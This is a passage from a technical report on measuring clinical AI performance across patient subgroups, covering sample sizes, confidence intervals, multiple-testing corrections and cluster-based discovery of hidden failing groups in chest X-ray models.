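The participants were critically ill, and poor circulation in the fingers can worsen the effect of skin tone, so the gaps may be smaller in people at home.

The current international standard for oximeters relies on this one measure, requires only 10 test subjects and has no rule on skin tone. The FDA's stricter draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends at least 150 participants with varied skin tones and limits how much the average error may differ between tones. But Martin and colleagues point out that it would allow a difference of 1.5 points, as large as the biggest they found. Taylor says finalising the guidance is only a second-tier priority for the agency in fiscal 2027.

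Oximeter errors can also affect diagnoses that depend on the readings. In sleep apnoea, breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep, and clinics often count these events only if blood oxygen drops. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study in which this method identified roughly 20% fewer of the events visible in airflow recordings in black participants than in white ones. Suppose treatment starts at 15 events an hour. If a white patient's count is 18, a black patient with the same breathing would have a count of about 14 and go untreated. An AI trained on such diagnoses could repeat the error, and an evaluator who used them as the reference standard would score the repeated error as correct.

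### Looking for a gap and finding none

*Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* is one of the largest studies to look for performance gaps between patient groups. It used 306,839 mammograms from three UK regions, where two people normally read each mammogram, and simulated replacing the second reader with AI. The investigators measured cancer detection and the share of recalled women who had cancer, broken down by age, breast density and ethnicity. One human reader plus AI was non-inferior or superior to two human readers on every measure in every subgroup.

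This is strong evidence that the switch would not leave any of these groups noticeably worse off than they are now. It doesn't show that screening works equally well for all of them, because the study compared AI with human readers within each group. If human readers missed more cancers in one group, an AI that missed just as many would still match their performance. A human also remained the first reader and can compensate for some of the AI's mistakes. On its own, the AI flagged 41.2% of the cancers found between screening rounds after a normal result. This rate ranged from 33.3% to 46.8% across subgroups and was highest for dense breasts, in which cancers are usually harder to see.

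Smaller studies can report "no notable differences" because they have too little data to detect them. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, two subgroups did not meet a non-inferiority margin of 5 percentage points for sensitivity. For women of mixed ethnicity, the AI's sensitivity was 4.8 points lower than the first human reader's, with an interval from −16.0 to 0. For women from the most deprived tenth of areas, it was 7.0 points higher, but the interval ran from −10.3 to 24.4, so a serious shortfall was still possible. Its companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, also found no notable differences, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 women with cancer.

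## Sample sizes, uncertainty and the statistics of group comparisons

Before a study starts, an evaluator can calculate how large a gap the study is likely to detect in each group. The answer depends on the metric, so the evaluator has to choose the metric first.

### Metrics that mean the same thing in every group

Some popular metrics change with a group's base rate or size even when the tool works equally well for everyone. One is the F1 score, which combines precision (another name for positive predictive value) with recall (another name for sensitivity):

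F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a retinal tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on both handheld and tabletop cameras, but the clinics with tabletop cameras see sicker patients.

| | Handheld group, base rate 10% | Tabletop group, base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 50% | 90% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| F1 score | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Precision gain | 0.89 | 0.89 |
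| Recall gain | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The F1 score gives the false impression that the tool is much worse on handhelds. So does the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold.

The last two rows show a proposed repair, which Sutariya and Petersen include in meval, their free software toolbox for comparing groups:

precision gain = (precision − base rate) ÷ ((1 − base rate) × precision)

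recall gain = (recall − base rate) ÷ ((1 − base rate) × recall)

The first formula simplifies to 1 − (false-positive rate ÷ sensitivity), so it doesn't depend on the base rate. The second still does, so the area under a curve of the two gains can differ between groups just because their base rates differ. In a small group, the full area may be undefined, because the curve has to start where recall equals the base rate. If a group has five diseased patients and a base rate of 5%, and one of those five gets the highest score, recall jumps from 0 to 20% and skips the starting point. The toolbox can then calculate only part of the area.

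Expected calibration error instead depends on group size, and tends to be higher in smaller groups. A tool is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the disease. To measure this, the evaluator sorts patients into bins by predicted risk and averages the differences between the predicted and observed rates. If a bin contains only 10 patients, each with a true risk of exactly 20%, the observed rate will differ from 20% by about 10 percentage points on average. With 1,000 patients in the bin, it will differ by about 1 point. A perfectly calibrated tool therefore looks ten times worse in the smaller group. The toolbox offers a version that corrects for this bias.

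For most comparisons between groups, it's simplest to use sensitivity, specificity and AUC.

### How many patients each group needs

To estimate a sensitivity to within a chosen distance, an evaluator needs roughly this many diseased patients:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected sensitivity, d is the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval, and 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% interval. For a sensitivity of 90% and a distance of 5 percentage points, n is 139 people with the disease. If 5% of people have the disease, the study has to recruit about 2,800 people in each group.

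Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calculates that estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 138 or 145 positive cases, depending on the type of interval. Anglin studies software that classifies text, but the same arithmetic applies to clinical AI. If the expected sensitivity were 80%, the same margin would take about 245 diseased patients. At 90%, a margin of 2.5 points would take about 550.

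Detecting a gap between two groups usually takes more patients than estimating one group's sensitivity:

n per group = 2.80² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. Distinguishing a sensitivity of 90% from one of 80% takes about 200 diseased patients per group, and distinguishing 90% from 85% takes about 680. If 5% of people have the disease, finding 680 diseased patients means testing almost 14,000 people per group.

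When the data already exist, the evaluator can turn the formula round, as *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, does:

smallest detectable gap = 2.80 × √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

In this version, n is the number of diseased patients in the smaller group. In the invented retinal study, the novice-handheld group had 60 diseased patients with a representative sample and 25 with equal quotas. At a sensitivity of about 90%, the study would usually miss gaps smaller than 15 percentage points with the representative sample and 24 points with equal quotas.

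Subgroups in real datasets are often too small to detect performance gaps reliably. The benchmark in *KAISEN* has 78 subgroups with a median size of 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, has 30. In the paper's simulations, a test detected a 5-point gap in error rates only 9% of the time with 500 patients per group, and 73% of the time with 8,000, which is more than any subgroup in the benchmark contains.

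For an average error such as a pregnancy date, the calculation uses the standard deviation (SD) of the difference between the two methods. To show non-inferiority, a study needs about this many women:

n = (2.80 × SD ÷ (margin − true difference))²

Among the women whom novices scanned with handheld devices in the study by Gomes and colleagues, the SD was 5.1 days and the margin was 1.0 day. If the AI and biometry were equally accurate, the study would have needed about 204 women in this group. With the 56 it had, its chance of meeting the margin was only about 31%, so even an AI as accurate as biometry would probably have failed. If the AI were 0.4 days worse, as estimated, the study would have needed about 570 women.

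Estimating AUC precisely also takes large samples. According to *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022), if a tool's true AUC is 0.90, a study needs 412 patients, half of them with the disease, to have an 80% chance that the lower end of the confidence interval will be above 0.85.

### Intervals for small groups

The textbook interval for a proportion, known as the Wald interval, is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). If a tool finds all 20 diseased patients in a group, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that 20 patients are enough to show the tool never misses a case.

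The bootstrap fails in the same way. In its simplest form, a computer draws patients at random from the sample, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new sample of the same size. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. But if the tool found all 20 patients, every new sample will also contain 20 successes, so the interval will have no width.

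Among 20 patients with the condition, a tool with a true sensitivity of 95% detects every case more than a third of the time. In Anglin's simulations with that sensitivity and 20 patients, the 95% intervals from both methods contained the true value only 66% of the time. With 10 patients, the figure was about 40%.

The Wilson interval avoids the problem:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

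The 95% Wilson interval behaves roughly as if the group had four extra patients, two the tool found and two it missed. If the tool finds 20 out of 20 patients, the interval runs from 84% to 100%. Evaluators who prefer the bootstrap can add one invented success and one invented failure to the sample before resampling, which worked well in Anglin's simulations even with 10 patients.

André, Heitz and colleagues (*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, 2026) tested confidence intervals on simulated data modelled on 24 medical imaging tasks. For accuracy, Wilson intervals were clearly better than bootstrap intervals only with 25 cases or fewer. With 10 cases, the simple bootstrap interval typically contained the true value 91% of the time, far more often than in Anglin's results, probably because most of the imaging models were less than 95% accurate and the bootstrap performs worst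 near 100%. Since good clinical tools often have sensitivities of 90% or more, it's safer to use Wilson intervals for sensitivity and specificity in every group.

No formula can make up for having very few diseased patients in a group. When André and colleagues examined bootstrap intervals for accuracy with 50 cases, every serious failure occurred in a dataset where some diagnoses were much more common than others.

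SciPy, a widely used Python library, uses a corrected version of the bootstrap called BCa by default. BCa works well for averages, but for medians it gets less reliable as the sample grows. An evaluator who reports a median error should switch to the simple percentile version.

AUC is calculated from pairs of diseased and healthy patients, and its uncertainty needs its own method because each patient appears in many pairs. DeLong's method estimates the uncertainty from how much the individual patients' rankings vary. If every diseased patient in a group scores higher than every healthy one, the rankings don't vary and the confidence interval runs from 1 to 1. The method is also unreliable in small groups, which Sutariya and Petersen define as those with 50 patients or fewer. In both cases, they use a method by Newcombe instead.

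An alternative is to apply DeLong's method to ln(AUC ÷ (1 − AUC)) and convert the ends of the interval back to the AUC scale, which keeps them between 0 and 1. In *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies*, this method gave accurate intervals with as few as 56 to 63 patients in total. It fails when the AUC is exactly 1, because the formula would divide by zero.

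Gomes and colleagues used DeLong's method for the test of the baby's position. Among novices, the AUC was 0.992, with a confidence interval from 0.983 to 1.000. That interval looks very narrow for a group with only 21 malpresentations, and DeLong's method is least reliable when the AUC is this close to 1.

### When a few operators make all the scans

All of these formulas assume that each case is independent of the others. Scans by the same operator usually aren't, because someone who holds the probe badly does so with many patients. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of the total variation that comes from differences between operators. The number of independent scans that would carry the same information is:

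effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of scans and m is the average number per operator. In the Nairobi part of the larger test of Google's system, three novices scanned 193 women, an average of about 64 each, according to AuntMinnie. If we assume ρ is 0.05, the divisor is about 4.2 and the 193 scans are equivalent to about 46 independent ones. The confidence interval should then be about twice as wide as the simple formula gives.

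More scans by the same three novices would add very little information. With ρ at 0.05, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to no more than 60 independent scans (3 ÷ 0.05). If 30 novices had made the 193 scans, those scans would be equivalent to about 152 independent ones.

Even an effective sample size of 46 scans is optimistic, because three operators provide very little information about how much operators differ. Anglin recommends a further correction, which multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96 ÷ t)², where t comes from the t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of operators. For three operators, t is 4.30, which reduces the effective sample size from 46 scans to about 10.

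Anglin simulated 5 to 50 people who each contributed about 30 texts, with ρ at about 0.11. Without a correction, 95% intervals contained the true value only about 65% of the time. With both corrections, the figure was close to 95%.

The bootstrap can also allow for clustering. A cluster bootstrap draws operators at random, with replacement, and keeps all of each one's scans. A hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the scans within each drawn operator. The hierarchical version was more accurate in Anglin's simulations when each person contributed about 30 cases. Neither method is much use with three operators, because they can be drawn in only ten different combinations.

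This matters when a health service wants to know how the tool will work for novices it has yet to hire, but not if the only question is how well those three novices perform.

Measurements from the same patient can also form a cluster, for instance when a study photographs both eyes. The regression by Gomes and colleagues accounted for repeated scans of the same woman, but not for differences between individual operators. Its P value of 0.119 for operator type is therefore even weaker evidence about novices than it seems.

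### Testing one group against another

To test a gap, an evaluator divides it by its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. For two independent groups, the standard error of a gap in sensitivity is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂). A ratio above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

A common mistake is to run this test separately in two groups and treat a significant result in only one of them as proof that the groups differ. Suppose the investigators in the invented hospital observe the sensitivities given earlier, which were 94% with tabletops and 90% with handhelds for experts, and 90% with tabletops and 80% with handhelds for novices, with 100 diseased patients for each combination of user and device.

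| | Sensitivity lost with the handheld | 95% interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4 points | −3.5 to 11.5 | No |
| Novices | 10 points | 0.2 to 19.8 | Yes |
| Novices' loss minus experts' loss | 6 points | −6.3 to 18.3 | No |

The first two rows tempt the reader to conclude that handhelds are a problem only for novices. The third row is an interaction test, which compares the two losses directly:

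z = (loss A − loss B) ÷ √(standard error A² + standard error B²)

The z value of 0.95 is too small to conclude that novices lose more than experts. Interaction tests need a lot of data because they combine the uncertainty of four cells. Detecting this 6-point difference with 80% power would take about 865 diseased patients in each cell, compared with about 200 for the novices' 10-point loss.

The same test applies to the ultrasound study by Gomes and colleagues, where switching to a handheld device increased the error by 0.8 days for both sonographers and novices. If the four combinations of user and device are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference between the two increases runs from about −1.8 to 1.8 days. The study therefore can't rule out that switching to a handheld increases error much more for novices than for sonographers.

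#### Showing that two groups are equal

A test that finds no significant gap may have had too little data. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) compared the performance of two heart-ultrasound models by sex, race and ethnicity. The models did slightly better for women, but the difference was not significant. The paper calls its results exploratory because the groups were too small to give significant results even without a correction for multiple tests.

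*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) contrasts an optimist, who assumes that a model is fair until the data prove otherwise, with a pessimist, who assumes that it is unfair until the data prove it fair. Very small groups seldom provide enough data to overturn either assumption, so the choice of assumption largely determines the conclusion. If a tool could miss serious disease, its maker should have to prove that it works.

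An equivalence test takes the pessimist's approach. The investigators state in advance the largest gap they would accept, then check whether the whole interval lies within it. With a margin of 5 points in either direction, four kinds of result are possible:

| Interval for the gap, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −2 to 3 | The groups are equivalent within the margin |
| 1 to 4 | There is a gap, but it's small enough to accept |
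| −4 to 12 | The study can't settle the question |
| 6 to 14 | The gap is larger than the margin |

Under an ordinary test, both the first and third results would be "not significant". The second result occurred in the trial by Stringer and colleagues, where in North Carolina the AI was 0.05 to 0.94 days less accurate than biometry but well within the 2-day margin.

Proving equivalence requires large groups. If the true sensitivity is 90% in both groups, a study needs about 760 diseased patients per group for an 80% chance that the 95% interval for the difference will lie within 5 percentage points of zero. Many statisticians use a 90% interval instead, which is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level and requires about 620 diseased patients per group.

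### Testing many groups

With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests would need a P value below 0.0025. That controls false alarms but misses many real gaps.

Holm's correction gives the same protection and never finds fewer gaps. The evaluator sorts the P values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on. When a P value exceeds its threshold, the evaluator stops and treats it and all the larger ones as not significant. The table below uses invented P values.

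| Group tested | P value | Holm's limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with handhelds | 0.004 | 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.0100 | Significant |
| Patients 55 and over | 0.011 | 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125 | Significant |
| Patients with cataract | 0.020 | 0.05 ÷ 3 = 0.0167 | Not significant; stop here |
| Patients at the rural clinic | 0.030 | – | Not significant |
| Women | 0.200 | – | Not significant |

Without a correction, four of the five gaps would count as significant, and with Bonferroni only the first would. Holm's method works even when the groups overlap, as these do.

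For an exploratory search, the Benjamini–Hochberg method is often a better choice. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps, but makes at least one false alarm more likely. In this example it would keep the first four gaps. That's reasonable if the evaluator plans to check each of them on new patients, but too lenient if a hospital will withdraw the tool from a group based on one result.

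Any correction for multiple testing has to count every test the evaluator ran, including unreported ones. No correction is needed if a maker claims that a tool meets its margin in every primary group, because a single failure would defeat the claim. But requiring a pass in every group reduces power. With four independent groups and 80% power in each, a tool that truly meets the margin in all four has only a 41% chance of passing all four tests.

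### Estimating performance in very small groups

When a group is too small for any useful test, one option is to test a broader group instead. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) searched data on more than 250,000 critical-care admissions for patients about whom two models disagreed. There were enough patients with a cardiac diagnosis to give a clear result. In a smaller group defined by both age and cardiac diagnosis, the estimated disagreement was high but too uncertain for the group to count as a priority.

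Another option is partial pooling, which moves each group's result towards the overall average, and moves small groups furthest:

estimate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × overall rate

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups, and s is the standard error of the group's own rate. Suppose the overall sensitivity is 90%, τ is 5 points, and the tool found 7 of the 10 diseased patients in one group. Calculated from the overall rate, s² is 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 10 = 0.009. Since τ² is 0.0025, w is 0.22 and the estimate is 86%. If the tool had found 70 of 100, w would be 0.74 and the estimate 75%.

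Partial pooling works because, among many small groups, the worst results are usually partly due to chance. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate τ from the data, which requires a fair number of groups. *Model-based metrics* (2021) extends partial pooling to AUC, positive predictive value and false-positive rate.

The overall average isn't always the best value to pull a small group's estimate toward. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses a regression to predict a group's performance from its attributes, and reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 cases. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) combines such a prediction with the group's own result. On six of eight prediction tasks, none of them medical imaging, the combination was at least as precise as either one alone.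 On the other two, the regression alone did better.

These methods reduce the average error across all groups, but they can hide a group that is different from the rest. In the earlier table of users and cameras, sensitivity was 95% for experts with tabletops, and 90% for both novices with tabletops and experts with handhelds. A regression that adds the two losses would predict 85% for novices with handhelds, but the observed sensitivity was 60%. If that group had only a few patients, the final estimate would be much closer to 85% than to 60%.

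An evaluator should report the raw count and its Wilson interval next to any pooled estimate. Pooled estimates can help evaluators decide which small groups to study next, but a tool shouldn't pass in its main intended setting based on data from other groups.

### The meval toolbox, step by step

Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox automates much of this procedure. It needs only a table with each patient's true condition, the model's prediction and any other information about the case, so an outside evaluator can use it without access to the model.

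1. The user chooses the metrics, the smallest group size to consider and the largest number of attributes to combine.
2. The software forms every group that meets those limits, such as women, women under 25, and women under 25 on one type of scanner.
3. It calculates each metric with a confidence interval. It can use Wilson for proportions, DeLong or Newcombe for AUC, and the percentile bootstrap for any metric. For metrics that need both kinds of patient, it can resample diseased and healthy patients separately, so that a small group doesn't lose one kind entirely.
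4. It tests each group against a comparison group and applies Holm's correction.
5. It ranks the groups by both the size of the gap and its P value, and displays the most notable ones in an interactive report.

The test in the fourth step is a permutation test. The software shuffles the group labels many times, recalculates the gap after each shuffle, and counts how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. It first divides each gap by its standard error, because a test on the raw gap could find a significant difference between groups that have the same sensitivity but differ in size or base rate. The software also needs to run enough shuffles for P values to fall below Holm's first limit, which is 0.0005 for 100 groups. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible P value is about 0.001, so no group could be significant.

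#### Which patients to compare a group with

The toolbox's most unusual feature is that it compares each group only with patients who differ from it on every attribute that defines the group. For example, it compares women under 25 with men aged 25 and over, leaving out younger men and older women. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* instead compares each group with all the remaining patients. The two comparisons are the same for a group defined by only one attribute, such as novices.

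Both approaches need only one test per group. Comparing every pair among 20 groups would take 190 tests, and after correcting for that many, only the largest gaps would be statistically significant.

The toolbox's choice of comparison group gives a sharper contrast when the effects of the attributes add up. In the earlier table, it would compare novices using handhelds (60% sensitivity) with experts using tabletops (95%), a gap of 35 points. Comparing the first group with all the remaining patients (92%) gives a gap of 32 points. Many of those patients were also examined by a novice or with a handheld, so the same problems partly affect their results. The 92% also depends on how many patients of each kind happened to be in the study.

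But this choice can miss large gaps. In Kearns and colleagues' example, only black men and white women get a positive result. The toolbox would compare black men with people who are neither black nor male, which means white women. Both groups have a positive rate of 100%, so it would find no gap. If the four groups defined by race and sex were equally large, comparing black men with everyone else would give 100% against 33%.

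The toolbox also discards data, and it discards more with each extra attribute. In the invented retinal study, novices using handhelds on patients under 55 make up 25% of cases. The comparison group, experts using tabletops on patients aged 55 and over, makes up 12%. With 1,000 patients and a base rate of 10%, the comparison group would contain 12 diseased patients, whereas all the cases outside the first group would contain 75.

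In an exploratory search, it would therefore be wise to run both comparisons, correct for the total number of tests, and look closely at any group on which they disagree. Neither comparison can show whether the user or the camera is responsible for a gap. To find out, the evaluator should compare novices using handhelds with novices using tabletops and with experts using handhelds, since each of these groups differs from the first in only one attribute. To decide whether the tool is good enough for novices using handhelds, the evaluator should compare its performance in that group with the required standard, regardless of how it performs in the others.

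## Searching for failing groups that nobody labelled

The comparisons so far all rely on recorded attributes. A hospital database usually includes age and sex, but it may have no field for a pacemaker on the X-ray, an unusual viewing angle or a bright line left by a faulty detector. If one of these causes the errors, results broken down by age and sex can look acceptable while the tool fails a group of patients.

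Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They studied a model that detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays from the NIH. A radiologist who reviewed the errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test images. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain but only 0.77 for cases without one, the untreated patients who are in the most danger. Since 80% of the pneumothorax images showed a drain, the pooled AUC of 0.87 mostly reflected performance on patients who were already receiving treatment.

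Sometimes the missing label describes the disease itself. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a hip fracture model with an overall sensitivity of 98.1%. Its sensitivity for subtle fractures was 90.0%, but there were only 38 of these, so they barely affected the overall figure.

### Clustering images with DOMINO

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a method called DOMINO that sorts images into groups without using any recorded attributes. The original version uses the true diagnosis of each patient. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, simplified it so that the sorting doesn't need the diagnosis either. Their version works like this:

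1. A separate pretrained model turns each image into a feature vector, a long list of numbers. Images that look alike get similar lists. The usual choice is CLIP, which learned from ordinary pictures and their captions.
2. Principal component analysis shortens each list by keeping the combinations of numbers that vary most between images.
3. The evaluator adds the tested model's own prediction for each image.
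4. A mixture model sorts the images into a fixed number of groups. Each group has a typical feature vector, a spread around it, and a typical mix of positive and negative predictions.
5. The evaluator assigns held-out images to these groups and measures the tested model's performance in each group. Only this last step needs the true diagnoses.

The fourth step scores how well an image fits each group:

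fit = group's share of all images × probability of the image's features in that group × (probability of its prediction in that group)^γ

The number γ (gamma) sets how much the prediction matters. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and an image's features are four times as likely in A as in B. The tested model calls 30% of the images in A positive and 60% of those in B, and it calls this image positive. With γ = 1, the image fits A twice as well as B. With γ = 10, it fits B 256 times as well as A, because the prediction now outweighs the features. A large γ doesn't always have such a large effect, because real feature vectors contain many numbers and can favour one group by much more than four to one.

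Bissoto and colleagues used a γ of 10 for chest X-rays and 50 for skin lesions. As they raised γ, the performance gaps between groups grew, but beyond a certain point the images within each group had less in common. They chose the value just before that happened.

The features come from a separate model because the tested one may have learned to ignore whatever causes its errors. When Eyuboglu and colleagues clustered ordinary photographs using the tested model's internal features, they recovered failing groups much less precisely than with CLIP. A separate model may also ignore the cause. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages deep networks to ignore variation unrelated to their task, so clustering on learned features can miss failures that come from how a machine acquired the image.

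To test DOMINO, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test problems where they already knew which group the model failed on. DOMINO identified 36% of these groups, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. When the failure came from a misleading association, like the one between drains and pneumothorax, sorting the model's predictions into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives worked better than DOMINO's mixture model. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a tool has no failing groups, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn against a false sense of security.

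### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

A later preprint by the same team, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, applied the simplified version to 223,228 chest X-rays from the CheXpertPlus collection. The team trained a model to detect cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), fitted 15 groups on 22,263 images and measured performance on another 22,281. They compared the results with those for 17 groups defined by recorded attributes.

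| | 15 discovered groups | 17 recorded groups |
|---|---|---|
| Images per group | 223 to 4,354 | 711 to 18,894 |
| Base rate | 8% to 61% | 10% to 24% |
| Accuracy | 61% to 92% | 80% to 94% |
| Sensitivity | 10% to 98% | 39% to 60% |
| AUC | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| Groups with significantly different accuracy | 11 | 8 |
| Groups with significantly different sensitivity | 7 | 6 |

A cluster has no name, so the investigators looked for recorded attributes that were more common inside each group than outside it. They corrected for multiple testing and kept only differences with an effect size of at least 0.3. For shares, they used Cohen's h:

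h = 2 × arcsin(√share inside) − 2 × arcsin(√share outside)

This threshold is low. About 59% of the test images came from men, so a group would qualify for the label "men" if 73% of its images came from men.

| Group | Features that stood out | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | Positive predictions | 61% | 98% | 2% | 0.67 |
| A10 | Positive predictions, pacemaker, beam from back to front, Pacific Islander | 76% | 77% | 76% | 0.87 |
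| A9 | Positive predictions, women, support devices such as tubes | 77% | 59% | 83% | 0.81 |
| A6 | None | 88% | 22% | 96% | 0.82 |
| A0 | Men, high body-mass index | 89% | 10% | 95% | 0.77 |
| A7 | Beam from back to front, otherwise unknown | 92% | 44% | 96% | 0.89 |

Beam direction and whether the image was a frontal or side view stood out most strongly across the 15 groups, while ethnicity stood out in only one. The investigators listed all or part of the explanation as unknown for seven groups. Groups A1 and A13 both consisted largely of side views, but their accuracies were 91% and 85%, and the recorded attributes didn't explain the difference.

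The results also depend on the pretrained model. BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and text, produced similar gaps but different groups. Four groups had lung disease as a feature, one consisted of older patients, and none stood out for body-mass index. A group with pacemakers appeared with both models, which makes that finding more believable.

#### Planted failures

As a check, the investigators added two artefacts to the X-rays, a hospital tag in the corner and bright vertical lines. During training, each appeared in 80% of images with cardiomegaly and 20% of those without, so the model could learn them as shortcuts. In testing, each appeared in half the images, regardless of diagnosis. The clustering had no information about the artefacts, but it produced separate groups for all four combinations and revealed a much larger gap than a breakdown by one artefact alone. This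 shows that the method can find a strong, clearly visible cause, though a subtle one is harder to find.

Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, planted more realistic failures in chest X-ray models and used the original version of DOMINO. They checked how many of the ten most typical images in the best group it found came from the planted group. When the model had seen too few side views of enlarged hearts, the average was 6.2 out of 10 with images alone and 9.1 with recorded data alone, because the recorded data included the view. About 3 in 10 of all the errors came from the planted group. When the cause was wrong labels in the training data, clustering the images did no better than looking at all the errors together (6.7 out of 10 either way). Each test set had only 300 images, and the results improved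 when more of them came from the failing group.

### How much of the gap comes from the method itself

The wide range of accuracies in the preprint is weaker evidence than it seems, because the clustering uses the model's predictions. In group A5, the model classified almost every image as positive. That alone puts sensitivity near 100% and specificity near 0%, and makes the 61% accuracy equal to the group's base rate.

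Splitting patients by the model's prediction alone can produce a slightly larger accuracy gap than the 31 points between the best and worst of the 15 discovered groups (61% to 92%), even without any hidden patient group. The model's overall sensitivity of 47%, specificity of 94% and accuracy of 87% imply that about 15% of patients have an enlarged heart. Among 1,000 patients, it would flag about 70 of the 150 with an enlarged heart and 51 of the 850 without one. Accuracy would be 58% among the 121 flagged patients and 91% among the other 879, a gap of 33 points.

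The investigators argue that base rates can't explain all the differences, since sensitivity and AUC also varied. But grouping by prediction also changes both. Sensitivity rises in a group of mostly positive predictions and falls in a group of mostly negative ones. AUC falls when all the scores in a group are similar, because the group lacks the easy pairs in which an ill patient scores very high and a healthy one very low. Only group A5 had a significantly different AUC, and this effect should be strong there.

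The preprint suggests manual assessment for patients like those in group A0, the men with a high body-mass index mentioned at the start of the report, because the model's sensitivity in that group was low. But ill men with a high body-mass index whom the model did flag may have ended up in another cluster. In the study's own breakdown by recorded attributes, sensitivity was 48% for men and 47% for people with a body-mass index above 40, about the same as for everyone. These aren't exactly the same patients as in A0, but the figures give no sign that the model misses nine in ten enlarged hearts among heavy men. Counting results for all men above a stated body-mass index would show whether it does.

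The team's 2025 study has a similar example, a group of skin lesions on which the model was 5% accurate. The group contained 721 harmless lesions and 17 malignant ones, so the model must have classified nearly all of them as malignant. Hundreds of similar-looking false alarms are worth a dermatologist's attention, but the 5% doesn't measure the model's accuracy on all lesions that look like these.

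#### The pacemaker test

The investigators also tested whether a discovered group could help improve the model. They suspected that the model used pacemakers as a sign of an enlarged heart, so they retrained it with groupDRO, a method that prioritizes the group with the highest error. The only group label they used was whether an image belonged to A10. On 200 test images with pacemaker annotations, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) for pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%.

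The gain of 3.2 points is small for so few images. If all 200 showed pacemakers and half of those patients had an enlarged heart, it would be a net change of about six images. The original model's balanced accuracy was also 70% over the whole test set, so by this measure it did no worse on pacemaker cases than overall. In A10, balanced accuracy was about 76%, and the group ranks as the second worst only by plain accuracy. The experiment suggests that labels from clustering can be useful in retraining, but it doesn't establish that pacemakers caused a failure.

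#### Figures that don't agree

Several of the preprint's figures are inconsistent. Its abstract gives the highest accuracy among discovered groups as 0.90, but the text and results table give 0.92. The overall AUC is 0.85 in one place and 0.86 in another. For recorded groups, the text gives a maximum accuracy of 0.94 and a maximum AUC of 0.88, but the table contains 0.95 and 0.91. The number of recorded attributes is "over 80" in the introduction and 20 in the methods.

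Two specificities in the table are impossible. Accuracy must lie between sensitivity and specificity, but for patients with oedema (fluid in the lungs) the table gives an accuracy of 0.80, a sensitivity of 0.47 and a specificity of 0.10. The entry for lung lesions, with a specificity of 0.03, has the same problem. The two values may be false-positive rates entered by mistake, since specificities of 0.90 and 0.97 would fit the accuracies and plausible base rates. None of these errors changes the main comparison, but the figures are worth checking in any later version.

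### Searching recorded clinical variables

When a hospital records many variables, the failing group may be an unexpected combination of them. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (2024), Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues used a method called AFISP to search for such combinations. They tested a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 admissions and 91 variables, including more than 80 medical conditions.

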